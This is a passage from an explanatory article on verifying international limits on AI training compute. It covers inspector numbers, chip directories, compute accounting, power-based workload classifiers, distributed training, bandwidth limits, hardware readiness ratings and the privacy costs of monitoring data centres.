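| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 120 megawatts | 240 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | 12 megawatts | 2,400 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | 1.2 megawatts | 24,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | 120 kilowatts | 240,000 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10 | 12 kilowatts | 2.2 million |

Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, catching runs of 10^24 FLOP would take about 300 inspectors, close to the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching runs of 10^22 FLOP would take more than 27,000. Faster chips also increase the work, because fewer of them take part in each run. If chips were seven and a half times as fast as those in the table, Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP would take 232 inspectors instead of about 30.

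The method is also less exact than it appears from these figures. A copy of the model saved before a run reached the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped training there. Shavit therefore claims only that the method can catch runs at least twice as large as the limit.

As algorithms improve, a dangerous training run needs less compute and moves down the table. If a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls tenfold a year, the run moves down one row every year, and after four years ten chips are enough. If the requirement falls threefold a year, each row takes about two years. The bottom row uses fewer chips than the 16 that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored.

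Searching for secret data centres stops working once they are small enough to resemble other large electricity users. Scher and Thiergart think it may be effective for data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an electricity company can see a 10-megawatt load, but it looks much like that of a factory, a large hospital or a university campus. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Ten AI chips use about as much power as 11 American homes.

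Tracking the chips themselves works better, but the directory would have to list almost every chip. A directory that covered 99 per cent of 10 million chips would miss 100,000, which could perform the largest run in the table in 29 days. One that covered 99.99 per cent would still miss 1,000, which could perform a run of 10^24 FLOP. Factories can register new chips fairly easily, but Scher and Thiergart note that millions of relevant chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally.

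An owner must also account for how the chips that inspectors know about are used. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the owner shows that too little chip time is unexplained for a forbidden run to have taken place. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 of them. The owner could rule out such a run by explaining just over 90 per cent of the time, but would have to explain 99.9 per cent to rule out a run of 10^22 FLOP.

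Honest records may not be that precise. Training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that its owner reports as 10^25 FLOP may have involved 1.5 × 10^25 operations on the chips. This difference can arise without any deception, and it is five times as large as a whole run of 10^24 FLOP.

These problems matter less for monitoring the frontier. A frontier model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, well below California's threshold, would still occupy 50,000 chips for 29 days. Shavit argues that the most concerning runs may be those near the frontier, which inspectors can catch with few samples. Monitoring can therefore still provide warning of where new capabilities will appear, even after it stops detecting attempts to reproduce old ones.

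### Telling workloads apart

A long pre-training run is fairly easy to recognise and check. Thousands of closely connected chips do the same job for weeks, and the developer can fix the order of the data in advance. Shavit suggests recording a hash of that data at the start, which would make it much harder to construct a false transcript later.

Inference runs on the same chips as training and uses the same basic arithmetic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) observes that an agreement that restricts training but permits inference needs a way to tell them apart. Detailed measurements inside the chip can add a lot of overhead. The paper cites one method that identified inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy but had an overhead of at least 1,200 per cent.

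Sensors outside the chip avoid that drawback. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models not in its training data. Training stood out most clearly when the program updated the model's parameters.

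That result came from ordinary workloads, but an owner who wanted to cheat would try to disguise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) therefore trained a detector on recordings of permitted work and had it flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the recorded stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But the method depends on the recordings of permitted work being complete and accurate. Scher and Thiergart had suggested that inspectors make such recordings while they have temporary access to the code, then rely on the sensors alone.

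False alarms could be a serious problem at scale. Kimpson's detector raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them by looking for many chips that raised alarms at the same time, which would help them find a large training run but not a run on ten chips.

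Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, and most of the chip time goes to generating text rather than learning from it. If an agreement treated all text generation as permitted inference, it would permit most of the chip-hours in a reinforcement learning run. The run is also harder to check afterwards because the model produces its own training data as it learns, so the developer cannot record a hash of that data at the start. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the method to this case.

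Research experiments pose a different problem because they are training runs. A power sensor can show that a chip is training a model, but not whether the training is a small permitted experiment or part of a large forbidden run. The copy in a chip's memory doesn't show this either, since it contains only a fragment of the model. Shavit's design therefore requires transcripts for every run on the inspected chips, however small. That would be a heavy burden for a laboratory that runs hundreds of experiments. Shavit would like to exempt some chips for education and small-scale research, but every exemption adds to the compute that inspectors cannot see.

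Even with perfect transcripts, an inspector could confirm only that each experiment was small. The inspector would also have to understand the research to tell whether the experiments had produced a method that made the next run ten times as efficient.

### Training across many sites

Distributed training makes the size of a single building less useful for detecting training runs. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

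The 100,000 chips in the top row of the table could sit in 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each. Even if splitting the run this way made it 30 per cent more expensive, a government could easily afford it. Each site would draw only 6 megawatts, so a rule that exempted sites of this size would miss the entire run. But the run would still need at least as many chips. Distributed training therefore weakens a search for large buildings much more than it weakens a complete directory of chips, provided inspectors count the chips of cooperating owners together.

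Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between chips. A data centre could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. Each group could answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind without seeing the code. Among permitted uses, the limits would most hinder those that move more data, such as generating video.

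A limit on bandwidth between sites may not work for long. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If researchers keep reducing the data that sites must exchange, any connection slow enough to prevent joint training could also be too slow for ordinary inference.

### Which parts are ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table lists some of these ratings alongside Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates of development time.

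| Part of the system | Development time | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Under 1 year | Currently deployable |
| A directory of chips and owners | Under 1 year | Near-term |
| Locating chips by timing their signals | 2 to 4 years | Near-term, if done in software |
| Limiting connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative inside the chip |
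| Re-running parts of a declared run | 1 to 5 years | Requires research and development |
| Secure processors that watch a chip's work | 2 to 5 years | Requires research and development |

Cloud companies' billing records and basic power monitoring are also ready to use. They are most useful to a national regulator dealing with companies that mostly obey the law. An international treaty would depend more on counters built into chips, proof of what a training run involved, and hardware that can stop forbidden work, none of which is ready. Classifiers that tell workloads apart can be used now if the owner cooperates. In April, Ansari found no systematic tests of these classifiers against owners who tried to deceive them. Kimpson's experiments have begun to provide such tests for single chips.

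The more advanced tools could arrive too late to serve their purpose. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in controls would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Even if the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell only threefold a year, it would fall between 420- and 6,600-fold over those 5.5 to 8 years. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would then need between 15 and 240 chips. The new hardware would be ready in time for monitoring frontier training runs, but probably too late to contain a capability that already exists.

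*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses the same scale to rate 20 ways of governing models during inference. It rates 15 as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring research and one as speculative. The 15 include counting the tokens in each request, identifying customers, limiting how much they can use and cutting off their access. These ratings are far higher than the hardware ratings, but "deployable" here means only that a major provider already sells a product with the basic technology. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed with five.

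The tools work mainly against customers of commercial AI services. Ansari judged 13 of the 20 tools adequate against a user with few resources, but none adequate against a state that runs models itself. Such a state can use its own chips, so no outside company counts its tokens or enforces limits. Even monitoring inference under an international agreement therefore depends on knowing where the chips are.

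### Monitoring all large data centres

Governments could respond by monitoring every large group of AI chips, regardless of use. Barnett suggests that if inference becomes dangerous only in very large amounts, such amounts may be feasible only on clusters that governments already monitor for training. The arithmetic supports this, since 10^24 FLOP occupies 1,000 chips for 29 days whether it is used for inference or training. An authority that tracked every group of 1,000 chips could investigate without first deciding whether reinforcement learning counts as training. It would also see the chips that run experiments and automated researchers.

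This broader monitoring would still work if AI development shifted towards inference on large clusters, but it would miss small-scale use of a dangerous model, such as a million attempts at a hacking task on 16 chips. Knowing where the chips are is also not enough to tell what they are doing. Barnett describes controlling inference after a dangerous model exists either by looking for forbidden work, such as weapons research, or by verifying that chips run only approved models.

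Monitoring for forbidden work threatens privacy. Monitoring a training run mostly exposes a company's secrets, but inference records can expose what individual people ask. Ansari compares this kind of inference monitoring to surveillance of communications, and says it is unclear whether existing privacy laws allow enough of it to be effective. Counting chips and measuring their power use would reveal much less, but would also give inspectors less evidence of misuse.

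Inspecting data centres could expose secrets that companies and governments want to protect. Code and model parameters are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could one day guard them as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Some chips are also in military data centres that no rival could expect to enter. Inspecting every kind of data centre would put more secrets at risk for little benefit, because AI used less than a fifth of data centres' power in 2024. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track AI chips, and they advise governments to keep those chips out of sensitive military sites.

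Better technology could reduce the need for access, but both sides would have to trust it. The neutral chips that re-run a developer's work could leak its secrets if any company in the supply chain had hidden a weakness in them. Scher and Thiergart warn that building a data centre that both rivals trust might take years of joint work. A country that could remotely switch off chips abroad would also gain power over everyone who had bought them. Citing the history of arms control, Shavit notes that the strictest checks can make countries less willing to comply.

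If governments needed an agreement within a year, they would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, limits on connections and, where these were not enough, access to code. As a last resort, they could switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it, but all the work the chips were doing would stop. Waiting for less intrusive tools would make an agreement easier to accept, but inspectors would then have to look for smaller groups of chips.
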